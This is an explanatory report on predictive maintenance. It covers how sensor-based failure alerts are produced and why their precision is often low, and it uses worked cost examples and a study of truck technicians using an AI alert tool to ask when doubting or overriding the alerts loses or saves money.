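# Trust in AI predictions among industrial technicians: second-guessing and the benefits of predictive maintenance

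## What does a failure prediction tell a technician, and what is left to decide?

Predictive maintenance means repairing equipment when data indicate that it is likely to fail. The data usually come from sensors on the machine, and a machine-learning model uses them to make a forecast. Two older practices are still more common. In reactive maintenance, staff repair a machine after it breaks down, which leads to unplanned stops. In preventive maintenance, they service it at fixed intervals, for instance by replacing a bearing every six months whatever its condition, so they discard parts that are still usable. Predictive maintenance is supposed to reduce both problems.

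A technician or planner usually decides whether to act on a failure forecast. People often claim that the savings from predictive maintenance disappear when technicians and planners distrust the forecasts and second-guess them. Judging that claim requires knowing what a forecast contains and what it leaves undecided.

### From a sensor reading to a repair

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes the metro trains of Porto. Each train carries a unit that compresses air, mainly for the suspension that keeps the vehicle level. The unit has no backup, so when it fails the train has to leave service at once. On two of these units, eight sensors measure pressure, temperature and electric current, and the unit's controller provides eight more signals. The system takes readings every second and sends them to a server every five minutes.

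There they go through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then rebuilds it. Engineers trained it only on normal running, so it rebuilds normal readings well and strange ones badly. The size of the mismatch serves as an anomaly score. With n readings x and their rebuilt versions x̂, it is the average squared difference:

score = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

When the score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert. A second model runs alongside the first and attaches a rule to the alert, such as one that links a high value on a particular signal to an oil leak.

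The score measures only how far the readings are from normal. Pashami and colleagues distinguish an anomaly (any marked deviation) from a fault (a deviation outside what is acceptable) and a failure (the machine permanently stops doing its job). Unusual use or odd external conditions can produce an anomaly in a sound machine. Other systems forecast whether a failure will happen within a fixed period, such as three months in one project on city buses. Still others estimate remaining useful life, the time or usage left before a component fails. This is harder to learn, partly because plants seldom let a machine run until it fails. In their review of recent methods, *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, Hamilton and Ali (2025) treat this shortage of run-to-failure data as a basic limit on the whole process.

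*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes predictive maintenance in the chassis division of a German car maker, based on company documents and four interviews. When a warning arrived, the plant operator judged whether it mattered, inspected the machine, consulted other experts if necessary, negotiated a time for the repair and documented what happened. If the warning proved unfounded, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists considered changing the thresholds. Management wondered whether only selected key users should be allowed to do that. The warnings in this plant came at first from rules that staff had written from experience, and machine learning was the planned next step. At a pump manufacturer in the same chapter, a service team of technical specialists and data analysts interpreted the warnings, often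 together with the customer.

Planners and managers also have decisions to make. A work order, the instruction to carry out a particular job, needs a date, a crew and parts. IBM's *How can AI be used in predictive maintenance?*, a vendor's page, describes AI tools that draft the order, but a crew still has to be available to do the work. Pashami and colleagues point out that to repair a wind turbine, someone has to find the spare part, arrange transport, check who is available and wait for suitable weather. They doubt that software can take over all of these steps, because so much of the relevant context never gets into the data.

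Surveys disagree on how many workplaces have such forecasts, and companies that sell to the maintenance trade ran most of them. In the 2025 survey behind MaintainX's *maintenance stats trends and insights*, 27% of maintenance professionals reported using predictive maintenance, compared with 71% for preventive maintenance and 38% for running machines to failure. The sample was 1,320 people in the US and Canada, according to BSM's *FM Pros Use AI to Preserve ‘Know How’ of Lost Labor*. In the *Fluke Survey* of over 600 senior maintenance professionals in the US, UK and Germany, the figure for predictive maintenance was 18%, double the year before. Fluke's shares for the different strategies add up to about 100%, so it probably counted one main approach per respondent, while MaintainX allowed several. This may explain much of the gap.

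AI in a broader sense has spread further. In MaintainX's *The State of Industrial Maintenance 2026* (2026), 58% of teams already use some kind of AI, and UpKeep (2026), another software vendor, puts the figure at two thirds in October. Neither figure is specific to failure prediction. Among the 400 US facilities managers and decision-makers in Siemens' *The 2026 Asset Lifecycle Report* (2026), 51% said they were ready to move toward predictive practices and 42% did not expect their organisation to do so soon. Trucking has been waiting for predictive maintenance for years. Fleet Maintenance's *Trucking nears predictive maintenance inflection point* (2026) calls the forecast of a breakthrough next year "an annual tradition" and notes that the magazine was covering the technology in 2007.

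### How a good model can be wrong in most of its alerts

A false alarm is an alert for equipment that would not have failed during the period the prediction covers. A miss is a failure that happens without an alert beforehand. Two rates describe how often a model makes these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failing machines that get an alert, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy machines that get one.

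A technician with an alert in hand needs a different number, the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends on the model and also on the base rate, b, the share of machines that fail in the period at all:

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pumps will fail this month (b = 2%), and that the model predicts 90% of these failures and raises false alarms for 5% of the sound pumps.

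| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are correct, a precision of 27%. A technician who visits all 67 pumps will find nothing wrong at 49 of them. The model is still decent, since it misses only two of the 20 failures and is right about 949 of the 1,000 pumps, an accuracy of 94.9%. The founder of Pitstop, whose software predicts truck failures, told Fleet Maintenance that its AI had identified potential failures with more than 94% accuracy. The invented pump model has a similar accuracy, but a model that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate here.

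The model's precision is low because failures are rare. If 100 of the pumps were going to fail instead of 20, the same model would be right in 90 of its 135 alerts. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive warning systems with very strict thresholds often have low precision, because the dangers they are built to detect are rare. Operators then often respond slowly or not at all. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more failures.

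### The repair threshold

It might seem that a technician should ignore alerts that are wrong three times out of four. That doesn't follow. Call the cost of repairing now R, the cost of a breakdown B, and the probability that the machine fails if nobody touches it p. Repairing costs R for certain. Leaving the machine alone costs B with probability p, so p × B on average. Repair is the cheaper choice when R < p × B, which is to say when

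p > R / B

This ratio is the repair threshold. B has to include all the consequences of a breakdown, such as lost production and damage to neighbouring parts.

If a pump repair costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $20,000, the threshold for repairing is 10%. An alert precision of 27% is well above that, so the right decision is to repair the pump even though it would probably have been fine. If the repair costs $8,000, the threshold rises to 40%, and the right response to the same alert is to leave the pump running. The threshold can be very low for rare but expensive failures. The chief executive of Uptake, which also makes prediction software for trucks, told Fleet Maintenance that a total coolant system failure almost never happens but can mean an engine replacement of $60,000 to $70,000. If the early fix costs $1,500, the threshold is at most 2.5%, and acting on the alerts at least breaks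 even when 39 out of 40 are false.

So a prediction alone does not tell a technician what to do. At best the model supplies p, and an anomaly score like the one from Porto does not supply even that, because a high score is not a probability. R and B change from week to week, because the part may be in stock or a month away and the line may be idle on Sunday anyway. Pashami and colleagues give the example of an airline that repairs its aircraft whenever a model suggests it, and could end up with long flight delays even with the best predictive models.

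Prescriptive maintenance is meant to close this gap with software that uses costs and constraints to produce a plan. Someone still has to decide which costs to include and how to weigh them, which Pashami and colleagues think is impossible without expert knowledge. In current trade advice, *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) recommends checking the software's proposals against operational constraints and keeping human oversight of critical decisions.

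The formula also assumes that the repair works and that the only choices are to repair now or do nothing. In practice, technicians can wait a few days and watch the trend, or open the pump and inspect it.

### Trust, reliance and second-guessing

People in the field often describe such decisions as a matter of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting in line with the system's output. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time, or because using it takes more effort than it's worth.

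A list of ignored alerts is poor evidence of distrust, because what technicians do about an alert doesn't always reflect whether they believe it. A technician may believe an alert completely but leave the pump alone because there is no replacement seal in stock. Another may think the alert is nonsense and still replace the seal because the work order says to.

Technicians can trust a system too much as well as too little. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. A technician with calibrated trust in the pump model above would expect most alerts to be wrong but still act on them when a breakdown would be expensive enough. Trust can also be more or less specific, so a technician might rightly trust a system's predictions about bearings but doubt those about seals.

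Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for two errors in using automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they attributed the false alarms to designers, who often ignored the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. On their account, when a technician stops responding to alerts, the problem often began with the design of the alarm.

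Second-guessing, as the term is used here, is what people do with a prediction because they doubt it, and it takes four forms:

- Checking is looking for more evidence before deciding, usually by inspecting the machine.
- Delaying is putting off the response, perhaps until the next planned stop.
- Adjusting is keeping the prediction but changing the number, as when a planner reads "30 days left" as 50.
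- Overriding is deciding against the prediction. A technician can close an alert without a repair, and can also pull a machine out of service that the model rates as healthy.

Herrmann's car plant shows how hard it is to recognise second-guessing from the outside. The system produced many false alarms during testing. The procedure required operators to inspect the machine after every warning, and they coped with the load by pooling the warnings and dealing with the urgent ones first. The operators were therefore checking and delaying, but nobody measured how much of this came from doubt about the warnings.

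### The claim that doubt destroys the gains

Discussing decision support, Pashami and colleagues write that the "expected efficiency benefits cannot be achieved" if repair technicians do not trust the system and second-guess its predictions. This is part of their case for explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a model reached its output.

The article calls itself a position paper and gives no data or citation for this claim. Earlier in the same paragraph, it cites a source for the need for trust in industry, but that source is about modelling remaining useful life. The paper later describes the sensors, models and rules in four industrial cases (commercial vehicles, the Porto trains, steel plants and wind farms), but none of the cases reports how often technicians followed an alert or what the consequences were when they didn't. A more recent paper, *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges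 in the Industrial Sector* (2026), goes further, asserting without citing a study that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it produces a false output they cannot explain.

The pump example shows that "cannot" is too strong, although what the claim describes could still happen, and people who install these systems may well have seen it. Suppose a technician distrusts all 67 alerts and inspects each pump before repairing it, at $200 a visit, and the inspection reliably shows which pumps are failing. The inspections cost $13,400 and the 18 necessary repairs cost $36,000, for a total of $49,400. A colleague who trusts the alerts and repairs all 67 pumps without inspecting them spends $134,000 and prevents the same 18 breakdowns. A third technician, who has stopped reading the alerts, spends nothing on repairs, but the breakdowns cost $360,000.

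Of the two people who distrust the system, the one who inspects the machine gets the best result of all three. The figures are invented, and a less reliable inspection would shrink or reverse that advantage. Finding out whether real technicians behave more like the one who inspects or the one who has stopped reading the alerts requires records of what they did with each alert and what happened to the machine afterwards.

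## What is lost when a sound prediction is not acted on?

When technicians ignore a model that is worth following, the plant's loss depends on which alerts they ignore and how long they take to deal with the rest. The invented example below illustrates both with figures.

### One hundred alerts

Suppose a plant gets 100 alerts in a year, each for a different machine, and 40 of them are correct. If a planned repair costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $10,000, a repair is worthwhile when the chance of a breakdown is above 20%. The precision of the alerts is 40%, so technicians who know only that a machine has an alert should repair it.

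If technicians repair all 100 machines, the plant pays $200,000. If they ignore every alert, 40 machines break down and the plant pays $400,000, so following the alerts saves $200,000.

Now suppose the technicians follow half of the alerts, and chance decides which half (it might depend on who was on shift). They repair 50 machines for $100,000, and 20 of these would have failed. The other 20 failing machines break down, which costs $200,000. The total is $300,000, so half the saving is gone. If technicians follow a random share f of the alerts, the total is

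cost = $400,000 − $200,000 × f

and every alert they skip loses $2,000 on average. This seems to be roughly what people have in mind when they say that second-guessing destroys the gains.

Suppose a second crew also repairs 50 machines, but instead of skipping alerts at random, it has a good idea of which ones to believe, and its 50 include 36 of the 40 machines that would have failed. The repairs cost $100,000 and the four breakdowns cost $40,000, for a total of $140,000, which is $60,000 less than full compliance would have cost. Both crews overrode half of the alerts, so a manager who counted only overrides would see no difference between them.

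Skipping 50 repairs saves $100,000, the cost of ten breakdowns. Choosing which machines to repair therefore beats repairing all of them if fewer than ten of the 50 skipped machines fail, which means the crew has to catch at least 31 of the 40 that would fail. Choosing at random would catch about 20. Ten failures in 50 machines is 20%, the same as the repair threshold. An override makes sense when the technician has good reason to put that particular machine's risk below this threshold, regardless of the average value of acting on an alert. A crew can also do worse than chance, and if its 50 repairs included only 15 of the failing machines, the total cost would be $350,000.

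### When checking pays

Technicians can also inspect a machine before deciding whether to repair it. Say an inspection costs $300 and always correctly identifies whether the machine needs repair. Inspecting all 100 machines costs $30,000, and repairing the 40 bad ones costs $80,000. The total of $110,000 is lower than the total for any other response so far.

The catch is the wait. A machine that breaks down before anyone inspects and repairs it costs $10,000 instead of $2,000. If w machines fail in this way, the total becomes

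cost = $110,000 + $8,000 × w

With 11 such failures, checking costs $198,000 and still just beats repairing everything. With 12 it costs $206,000.

| Response to the 100 alerts | Inspections | Repairs | Breakdowns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair all | 0 | $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Ignore all | 0 | 0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Repair a random 50 | 0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Repair 50, including 36 of the 40 | 0 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
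| Inspect all, none fail while waiting | $30,000 | $80,000 | 0 | $110,000 |
| Inspect all, 12 fail while waiting | $30,000 | $56,000 | $120,000 | $206,000 |

The harm from doubting a sound prediction therefore depends on how long the machine has left and how soon someone inspects it. If most failing machines have weeks left and technicians inspect them within two days, checking first is an excellent habit. If inspections are backed up by a month, checking first may be worse than repairing every flagged machine without inspecting it.

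The condition for a single alert shows what else matters. Take the precision p, the repair cost R and the breakdown cost B, and add the inspection cost I and the share s of failing machines that break down during the wait. Checking is cheaper than repairing at once when

I + p × s × (B − R) < (1 − p) × R

The left side is the cost of the inspection plus the expected loss from waiting. The right side is the money the inspection saves by preventing pointless repairs. In the example, checking saves money overall as long as s is below about 28%. But the right side shrinks as the model improves. At a precision of 85% it is $300, the same as the cost of the inspection, and above that level inspecting every machine loses money even if none fails in the meantime. A crew that learned to check every machine when the model was poor may keep doing so after it has stopped saving money.

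### What changes with other assumptions

The example assumes that every repair works, that crews never damage a healthy machine by opening it, that all breakdowns cost the same, and that the crew has time for every job. It leaves out failures that occur without an alert, because their cost doesn't depend on how technicians respond to alerts.

The assumption that every breakdown costs the same is probably the least realistic of these. An hour's breakdown of a chip-making machine costs 72,000 euros, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *New preventive maintenance model can save companies millions*. If one of the four machines that the well-informed crew missed cost $72,000 instead of $10,000, the crew's total would rise from $140,000 to $202,000, slightly more than the cost of repairing everything. Catching 36 of 40 failures is therefore a good result only if the four missed failures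 cost no more than usual.

If one repair in five doesn't fix the fault, eight of the 40 machines break down anyway. Full compliance then costs $280,000, and the most that technicians can lose by ignoring the alerts drops from $200,000 to $120,000. If the inspection is imperfect, each failing machine that the inspector wrongly passes adds $8,000, the same as a machine that fails during the wait, and each sound machine that the inspector wrongly condemns adds $2,000.

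Limited time matters most because it makes full compliance impossible. If the crew can make only 50 repairs, 50 alerts have to go unanswered. A poor choice of which alerts to act on then costs $300,000, compared with $140,000 for a good one.

Carrier's trade-press article *Closing Status Gap Between Maintenance and AI* describes how a backlog of flagged repairs can grow. Crews spend their days on urgent breakdowns and postpone work on the machines that the software has flagged. Those machines then break down too, leaving crews even less time for flagged work. Carrier calls this a "maintenance debt spiral". Production managers add to it when they put an important order ahead of a repair, because they can easily see the value of the sale today but not the cost of postponing the repair. The spiral could occur even if everyone in the plant believed the predictions, though Carrier argues from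 experience and gives no data on how common it is.

### How delay uses up the warning

The price of a repair, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends in practice on how much notice the plant gets. Reliable Plant's *Condition-Based Maintenance Fails Without Effective Planning and Scheduling* gives the example of a pump bearing that will fail in roughly three months, at a site with a planned outage next month. The planner can order the bearing by normal delivery, book the crew and have the work done while the pump is off anyway. Tinga (2025), in *Practical Application of Predictive Maintenance*, also lists efficient preparation of staff and spare parts as a benefit of prediction.

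A delayed response eats into this notice. Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025), in *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, use a cost function that shows what is at stake. Let z be the date for which the planner schedules the replacement and y the moment at which the part would fail, both in cycles of use (for an aircraft engine, one cycle is one flight):

- cost = c_p + c_m × (y − z), if z ≤ y
- cost = c_c + c_d × (z − y), if z > y

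In the paper's worked example, a planned replacement costs 10 (c_p), each cycle of life lost by replacing a part early costs 1 (c_m), a breakdown costs 100 (c_c), and each cycle the machine then stands idle costs 5 (c_d). If a part would last 20 cycles, replacing it five cycles early, at cycle 15, costs 10 + 5 = 15. Scheduling the replacement two cycles too late, at cycle 22, costs 100 + 10 = 110.

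Nobody knows y in advance, so the forecast is a spread of possible lifetimes, centred on 20 cycles in the example. Scheduling the replacement for cycle 11 gives the lowest average cost, about 20. If the replacement slips to cycle 16, the average cost rises to about 31. If the planner reads "20 cycles left" literally and books the job for cycle 20, the average cost is about 64, more than three times the minimum.

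At cycle 16, the part is still working in about five out of six cases. A technician who delays the job until then will usually find the machine working and conclude that the forecast was too cautious, even though the delay raises the average cost of the decision by about half.

When repairs wait for scheduled stops, a short delay in confirming a fault can postpone the repair by much longer. Suppose that a line stops for maintenance every four weeks, the next stop is a week away, and an alert gives about five weeks' warning. A technician who confirms the fault in three days can have the machine repaired at the next stop, but one who takes ten days will miss it. The plant must then either halt production specially or risk running the machine for another four weeks until the following stop, around the time it is predicted to fail.

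### Ordering the part before anyone is sure

Operations researchers have quantified the value of early warning for spare parts. Topan, Tan and colleagues (2018) worked with ASML, which makes lithography machines for chip factories, on *Using imperfect advance demand information in lost-sales inventory systems*. ASML keeps spare parts in warehouses near its customers. The parts are expensive and seldom needed, so the company wants to stock few of them, but it also needs to keep customers' machines from standing idle for lack of a part. A failure warning from a machine's sensors is also early notice that someone may soon need a part.

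Their model allows for false warnings, failures that come without a warning, and warnings that give only a range of time for the failure. The researchers computed the lowest achievable cost of holding, returning and rushing in parts, with and without the warnings, for several thousand combinations of prices, delivery times and error rates. The timing of warnings affected the savings more than false warnings or missed failures did. When warnings came at least one normal delivery time before the failure, they cut this cost by 30% on average and by up to 90%. When a failure could happen before a normal delivery could arrive, the average saving was only 6%.

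The model does not include technicians, but waiting for one to confirm a fault would use up some of the warning time. If a warning comes three weeks before a failure and the part takes two weeks to arrive, a planner can wait only one week for a technician's confirmation before ordering. After that, the part will arrive too late, just as it would if the warning had come late.

When returns are cheap, though, the planner can order the part on the day of the alert while the technician inspects the machine, then return the part if nothing is wrong. The company may have to pay for a return shipment, but the inspection doesn't use up the warning time. Topan and colleagues tested return costs from 1% to 50% of the purchase price. They found that warnings were worth considerably more when the company could return unused parts, and that false warnings then did less harm.

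Ignoring a warning can also be the best plan. The researchers applied the model to four real ASML parts, with a two-week delivery time and a cost of 75,000 euros for each emergency. For one expensive part, the warnings came too late for a normal delivery, so the cheapest policy was to ignore them, hold no stock and rush in a part after a failure. For another, it was worth ordering two parts when three new warnings arrived at once and none were in stock.

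They recommend setting warning limits so that the system warns earlier and catches more failures, even if precision falls. This makes sense for the warehouse but could cause trouble on the shop floor, because technicians have to deal with each additional false alarm. The inventory model does not account for the technicians' time or patience.

### Does a more accurate forecast lead to a better decision?

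Pashami and colleagues write that the effectiveness of a predictive maintenance system depends much more on how operators respond to its alerts than on how accurate the alerts are, but they give no measurements for this. Xie and colleagues examined mathematically whether higher predictive accuracy necessarily leads to better maintenance decisions.

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better maintenance decision. In the example with the 20-cycle part, researchers built two forecasts, each with an error of 1% by a standard statistical measure, and let an optimiser choose the replacement date. The forecasts led to decisions of different quality despite their equal accuracy. When the researchers raised the error of both to 2%, both led to better decisions than before.

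If the best date is around cycle 11, the forecast has to be right about the small chance of an early failure. Its accuracy at cycle 25 hardly matters, but the statistical measure counts errors there too. Maintenance can also happen only in set slots, so a tiny change in the forecast can move a job from one slot to the next and change the cost a great deal. The researchers prove that there is no fixed ratio between the difference in cost and the difference in error.

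They then trained a model on the cost of the resulting decisions instead of on accuracy alone, using NASA's simulated data on aircraft engines. This reduced the average regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best date in hindsight, by up to 22%. In the test with the 22% reduction, the typical error in predicted life grew from about 11 to 17 flights. Failures also rose from 0.1% to 2.5% of cases, because the original approach had been very cautious. Managers of critical equipment might not accept that increase. When the planning rule already took costs into account, regret fell by less than 7%.

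The engines were simulated, and nobody overrode a prediction. Still, the result weakens the common argument that technicians should follow a model because it is more accurate than they are. A plant needs to know how much it costs to follow the model's recommendations, and accuracy does not measure that.

### Paying for two systems

Planners have to decide how many parts and people to keep ready before they know whether technicians will act on the alerts. Suppose that an average of ten machines will need a certain seal in the time it takes to restock it, and that the model flags nine of the ten early enough. If technicians act on every alert and the planner orders a seal for each job, there will be one unplanned failure on average. Three seals in stock are then enough to cover unplanned failures with 95% probability, if the failures occur independently. If technicians act on only 60% of the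 correct alerts, the average rises to 4.6 unplanned failures and the planner needs eight seals in stock. A planner who ignores the alerts needs 15.

A technician who overrides a sound prediction need not disrupt the planning of spare parts, provided that the override doesn't also stop the part from being ordered. If the software orders a new seal automatically, the seal will be there when the machine fails. The plant can then keep its stock low, although it still pays for the breakdown.

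The same reasoning applies to standby crews, to finished goods stored to cover a stoppage, and to fixed service intervals. A planner who cannot count on anyone responding to the alerts has good reason to keep replacing the bearing every six months. The plant then pays for those replacements as well as the new sensors and software. In the 100-alert example, following the alerts saves $5,000 for each breakdown prevented, after the cost of false alarms. If the monitoring costs $40,000 a year, then to break even it would have to prevent eight breakdowns a year that the fixed replacements would not have prevented.

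It is hard to find direct evidence that planners keep the old system because they expect overrides. Many plants do use several strategies at once, as the MaintainX survey showed, but for various reasons. The US military is one large organization that has been slow to change. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Department of Defense had told the services 20 years earlier to begin using predictive maintenance, but that they had made limited progress until recently. The department was spending $90 billion a year on keeping its equipment ready, through scheduled maintenance or repairs after a breakdown. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) lists hesitation as only one of several obstacles. Overworked mechanics sometimes hesitate to learn a new system, but there is also a shortage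 of spare parts and too little infrastructure for processing data. The number of uniformed maintenance staff had fallen by about 29,000 between 2007 and 2021.

Keeping fixed maintenance intervals isn't always a waste. Tinga notes that a traditional schedule may be the best policy for inexpensive commercial equipment. *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance* (de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga, 2017) compared repairs based on a machine's measured condition with repairs at fixed times. The advantage of condition-based repair depended strongly on how the machine deteriorates, how severe its failures are, how long a repair takes to set up, how accurate the measurements are and how random the point of failure is. A plant with long preparation times and noisy sensors may gain little from replacing its fixed schedule, even if its technicians are willing to act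 on predictions.

A calendar can also be useful as one input among several. In a small synthetic example in *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026), schedules that combined calendar limits, expected usage and estimates of remaining useful life clearly outperformed rules that used only one of these. The example is only a proof of concept, but it suggests that combining the two systems in one plan is different from running them side by side because nobody is willing to switch either off.

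Keeping the old replacement intervals alongside the forecasts also gradually worsens the shortage of run-to-failure data, because parts are replaced before they fail. Tinga gives this shortage as the main reason why about 95% of the methods in the academic literature have only worked with artificial benchmark data. A planner who keeps the old intervals because the forecasts seem unproven therefore makes them harder to prove. Tinga suggests postponing or skipping some preventive work where possible and letting those parts run until they fail.

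## What did truck technicians do with AI breakdown alerts?

Few companies let outsiders compare their failure alerts with what technicians did next, but a US maker of consumer goods that runs its own fleet of heavy trucks did. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) used the firm's records to study several hundred technicians before and after it bought an AI tool that predicts engine breakdowns. In most of the weeks when a truck had a serious alert, the technicians did not repair it. Harris and Yellen, both then economists at MIT, still estimate that the tool produced about 85% of the savings that better repair decisions could have achieved.

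### The fleet and the tool

The firm is anonymous, and the economists call the tool PredictFix. A typical technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks. Each truck produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and 10 fault codes a day. Fault codes are messages that the on-board computer generates by fixed factory rules, for instance when the air entering the turbocharger is too hot. Technicians say false alarms are extremely common among these codes. Until March 2020, technicians had to work out for themselves which engines needed attention.

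That month the firm introduced PredictFix, which processes the same measurements and codes and raises an alert when a component is likely to fail. Alerts are divided into categories such as engine overheating, cylinder head failure and coolant leaks, and staff labelled each category as high or medium severity. A technician could already have found everything in an alert in the data, but nobody has time to read the whole stream, so the tool summarizes it. It does not account for costs or recommend a repair.

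The records cover two periods. The first is the six months before the tool arrived, with 530 trucks and 4,406 truck-weeks (a truck-week is one truck observed for one week). The second runs from March 2021 to November 2022, with 693 trucks and 16,925 truck-weeks. The year in between is missing because the firm normally keeps only six months of sensor data, and its software provider could restore just one older batch. Harris and Yellen counted only engine repairs that technicians chose to make and left out scheduled maintenance.

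### What happened after an alert

High-severity alerts predicted breakdowns well. They appeared in 21.4% of the weeks with a breakdown and in only 2.3% of the other weeks. The economists also trained their own machine-learning model on the full truck data, and the high-severity alerts came close to the best balance of hits and false alarms that this model could reach. The medium-severity alerts fell well short of that balance but still had some predictive value.

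Technicians might have repaired the same trucks without alerts, so Harris and Yellen needed a comparison from the first period, before the tool existed. They trained another model that imitated PredictFix almost perfectly and used it to find the weeks in that period when the tool would have raised an alert. In those weeks, the probability of a repair was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the week before, so technicians were already finding some of the problems on their own. Once they had the tool, the increase was 26.3 points. The difference of 18 points is the estimated effect of a high-severity alert, compared with about 5 points for a medium-severity alert.

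Eighteen points is a lot because technicians repair a given truck in only 10.5% of weeks. Even so, only 36.6% of high-severity alerts led to a repair in the same week.

Technicians did not necessarily reject the other 63.4% of alerts. If an alert came late in one week and the repair early in the next, it counts as an alert without a repair. An alert probably also counts this way if it led a technician to check the engine and find nothing worth fixing. Harris and Yellen suggest the figure was low because technicians may have judged that the repair cost too much that week, failed to notice the alert, or misunderstood it. The first would be good judgement and the other two would be mistakes, but the maintenance records don't distinguish between them.

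The fleet's overall results are also inconclusive. Technicians made repairs in 10.8% of truck-weeks before the tool was introduced and 10.5% afterward, while breakdowns rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Neither change was statistically significant, so a manager who looked only at these figures would conclude that the tool had no effect.

But the pandemic came between the two periods. The average repair bill rose by $128 from about $600, workshops had 12% more open work orders per truck, and some parts became hard to get. When repairs become more expensive, a sensible technician does fewer of them and accepts more breakdowns. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effects of the tool and the pandemic.

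### How to tell a belief from a cost

To separate the two, Harris and Yellen modeled the technician's decision. In the model, a technician repairs the truck when ρ (rho), the technician's perceived risk of a breakdown, exceeds the repair threshold. The perceived risk may be badly wrong. The economists observe only whether the technician made the repair, so they have to estimate both the perceived risk and the threshold from many such decisions.

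They do it by sorting the data into two groups. Sensor readings, fault codes and maintenance history can affect what a technician believes about the engine. The number of open work orders at the workshop, the number of trucks assigned to it, the location and the month can affect how inconvenient a repair is, but they tell the technician nothing about the engine. Suppose that two trucks stand in equally busy workshops, and technicians more often repair the one with an odd pressure reading. The difference shows how much they think the reading matters. If two trucks have identical readings and technicians more often repair the one in the quieter workshop, that difference reflects cost. (Engine data can also change the bill for parts and labour, which the economists estimate separately from the maintenance records.)

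Some costs never reach the records. A part may be out of stock, or a driver may need the truck tomorrow. The model treats these as random shocks to the threshold, so it predicts a probability of repair:

P(repair) = Λ(θ × (ρ − g)), with Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here g is the predictable part of the threshold, and θ (theta) is larger when the random shocks are smaller. The estimate of θ before the tool was introduced is 25.4. If g is 9%, a technician who sees a 2% risk would repair the truck about 14% of the time, presumably in weeks when the repair was cheap, and one who sees a 12% risk would repair it about 68% of the time.

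The full model adds a term for the future, because a repair also changes the engine's condition in the following weeks. A technician who fears that a part will be unavailable next month has a reason to fit it now.

Technicians would make the same decisions if every perceived risk and every threshold were five points higher, so their decisions alone are not enough to determine the level of either. Harris and Yellen fix the level and the scale by assuming that technicians are right about the risk on average and that there is some condition of the truck in which they see no risk at all.

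The model uses no breakdown data except the average to estimate what technicians believed, so the breakdown records can be used to test those beliefs.

### Better beliefs and fewer pointless repairs

The main test uses AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. AUC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen truck-week with a breakdown than to a randomly chosen truck-week without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

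| Source of the risk estimate | AUC |
|---|---|
| Technicians before the tool | 0.598 |
| Technicians with the tool | 0.704 |
| Machine-learning benchmark | 0.779 |

Without the tool, technicians ranked about 60 pairs in 100 correctly, not much better than chance. With it, they ranked 70 correctly. The benchmark model, which used all the truck data and had no time constraints, ranked 78 correctly. The tool closed about 59% of the gap between the unaided technicians and the model.

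Technicians need to judge how large the risk of a breakdown is, as well as rank trucks correctly. If their beliefs were perfectly accurate, a doubling of the perceived odds of a breakdown would correspond to a 100% rise in the actual odds. The rise was only about 18% before they had the tool and about 76% with it. In the model, noise accounts for most of the earlier shortfall. Technicians apparently overlooked or misread signals in both directions, more than they exaggerated in any consistent way.

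Harris and Yellen estimated the savings by simulating 500,000 truck-years under each of three conditions: the technicians' beliefs before the tool, their beliefs after it, and the benchmark's risk estimates. They kept repair costs at pre-pandemic levels in all three. The improved beliefs saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and $480 if it costs $10,000. At $5,000 per breakdown, a technician with the benchmark's knowledge would have saved another $43, so the tool delivered about 85% of the possible $283.

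For 700 trucks, the saving is between $168,000 and $336,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool. At the rates from before the tool, with repairs at $600 and breakdowns at $5,000, engine costs are very roughly $7,000 per truck a year, so the low-end saving of $240 per truck is 3 or 4% of the total. Even 85% of the available savings is a modest amount, because most breakdowns in this fleet were hard to predict from the data.

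All of the gain came from lower spending on repairs. At the lower breakdown cost, repair spending fell by about $300 per truck per year, while spending on breakdowns rose by about $60. Across 700 trucks, that is about $210,000 less spent on repairs and roughly eight more breakdowns a year. The firm's managers had bought the tool to find engines that were about to fail, but in the simulation it mostly prevented unnecessary repairs.

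Harris and Yellen count a decision as a mistake if a technician who had the benchmark's estimate of the risk would have decided differently. With the tool, such mistakes fell from 4.3% of truck-weeks to 1.5%, and the remaining ones cost much less. Before the tool, technicians overestimated the risk by 10 points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks, which led to expensive, unnecessary repairs. They almost never overestimated it by that much once they had the tool.

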